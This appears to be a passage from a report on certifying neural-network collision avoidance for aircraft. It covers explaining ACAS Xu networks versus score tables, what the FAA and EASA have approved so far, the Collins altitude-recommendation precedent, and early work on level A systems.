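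For a safety net with rounded inputs, engineers have already compared the network's advisory at every grid point with the table, so an explanation of the network could not reveal a wrong advisory they had missed there. It could still help them improve the design. Christensen and colleagues suspect that HorizontalCAS networks make more errors than VerticalCAS networks partly because bearings and headings jump from 180 to −180 degrees. If an analysis of the weights confirmed this, engineers could replace each angle with its sine and cosine, which have no jump, and would probably need fewer corrections.

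Explanations could contribute more when nobody can check all the inputs. If engineers discovered that a network's left and right turns depend on two groups of units that do not mirror each other, they would know to search for encounters in which the network turns well to one side and badly to the other. A verifier could then determine whether such encounters exist. The explanation alone would be weak evidence of safety, because a description that fits the network almost everywhere can still be wrong about a rare input that matters.

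It would also be odd to require more explanation of the network than of the table. The table's scores show which advisory the optimiser rated best, but not why. Engineers came to understand ACAS X's surprising late alerts by plotting slices of the table, and they can plot a network's advisories in the same way. The characteristics on the FAA's list concern a model's data and outputs, and none requires explaining how the model works internally.

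A remote pilot, by contrast, needs to know within seconds where the intruder is, which turn is advised and perhaps how urgent it is. Most of that information comes from the tracking software and the display, and seeing the network's weights would not help the pilot.

### What authorities have approved so far

ACAS Xa is in service, but its logic is a score table, so its use does not mean that authorities have approved a neural network for collision avoidance. The FAA's roadmap is confusing on this point because it says that machine learning produced the risk models in ACAS X, although dynamic programming produced the table.

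No authority appears to have approved a neural network in place of the ACAS Xu tables. Christensen and colleagues (2026) still present certification as a future step, and EASA's paper for the September 2026 conference describes AI for assisting aircrew as "already being explored". An American research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), lists collision avoidance among the promising uses and notes that it remains uncertain how to certify them.

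The closest precedent is a network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Like the ACAS Xu networks, it replaces a method that demands too much of the computer, in this case a slow calculation. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, take this as proof that existing processes can certify such a network. The agreement is encouraging, but agreeing on evidence comes before a product is approved. The function is also at level D. A pilot can ignore a poor altitude recommendation without much risk, but may have only seconds to question a collision avoidance advisory.

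In Europe, Dubois (2024) reported in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* that EASA's framework would allow a first certification in 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues also expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. Even if the approvals arrived on time, EASA's limit would have kept them below level B.

Research has started on systems at level A, the highest level. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) uses Overarching Properties to build a safety argument for one such system, which lines an aircraft up with the runway. No complete table of correct answers exists for this system, so its developers cannot make the exhaustive comparison that is possible for ACAS Xu.
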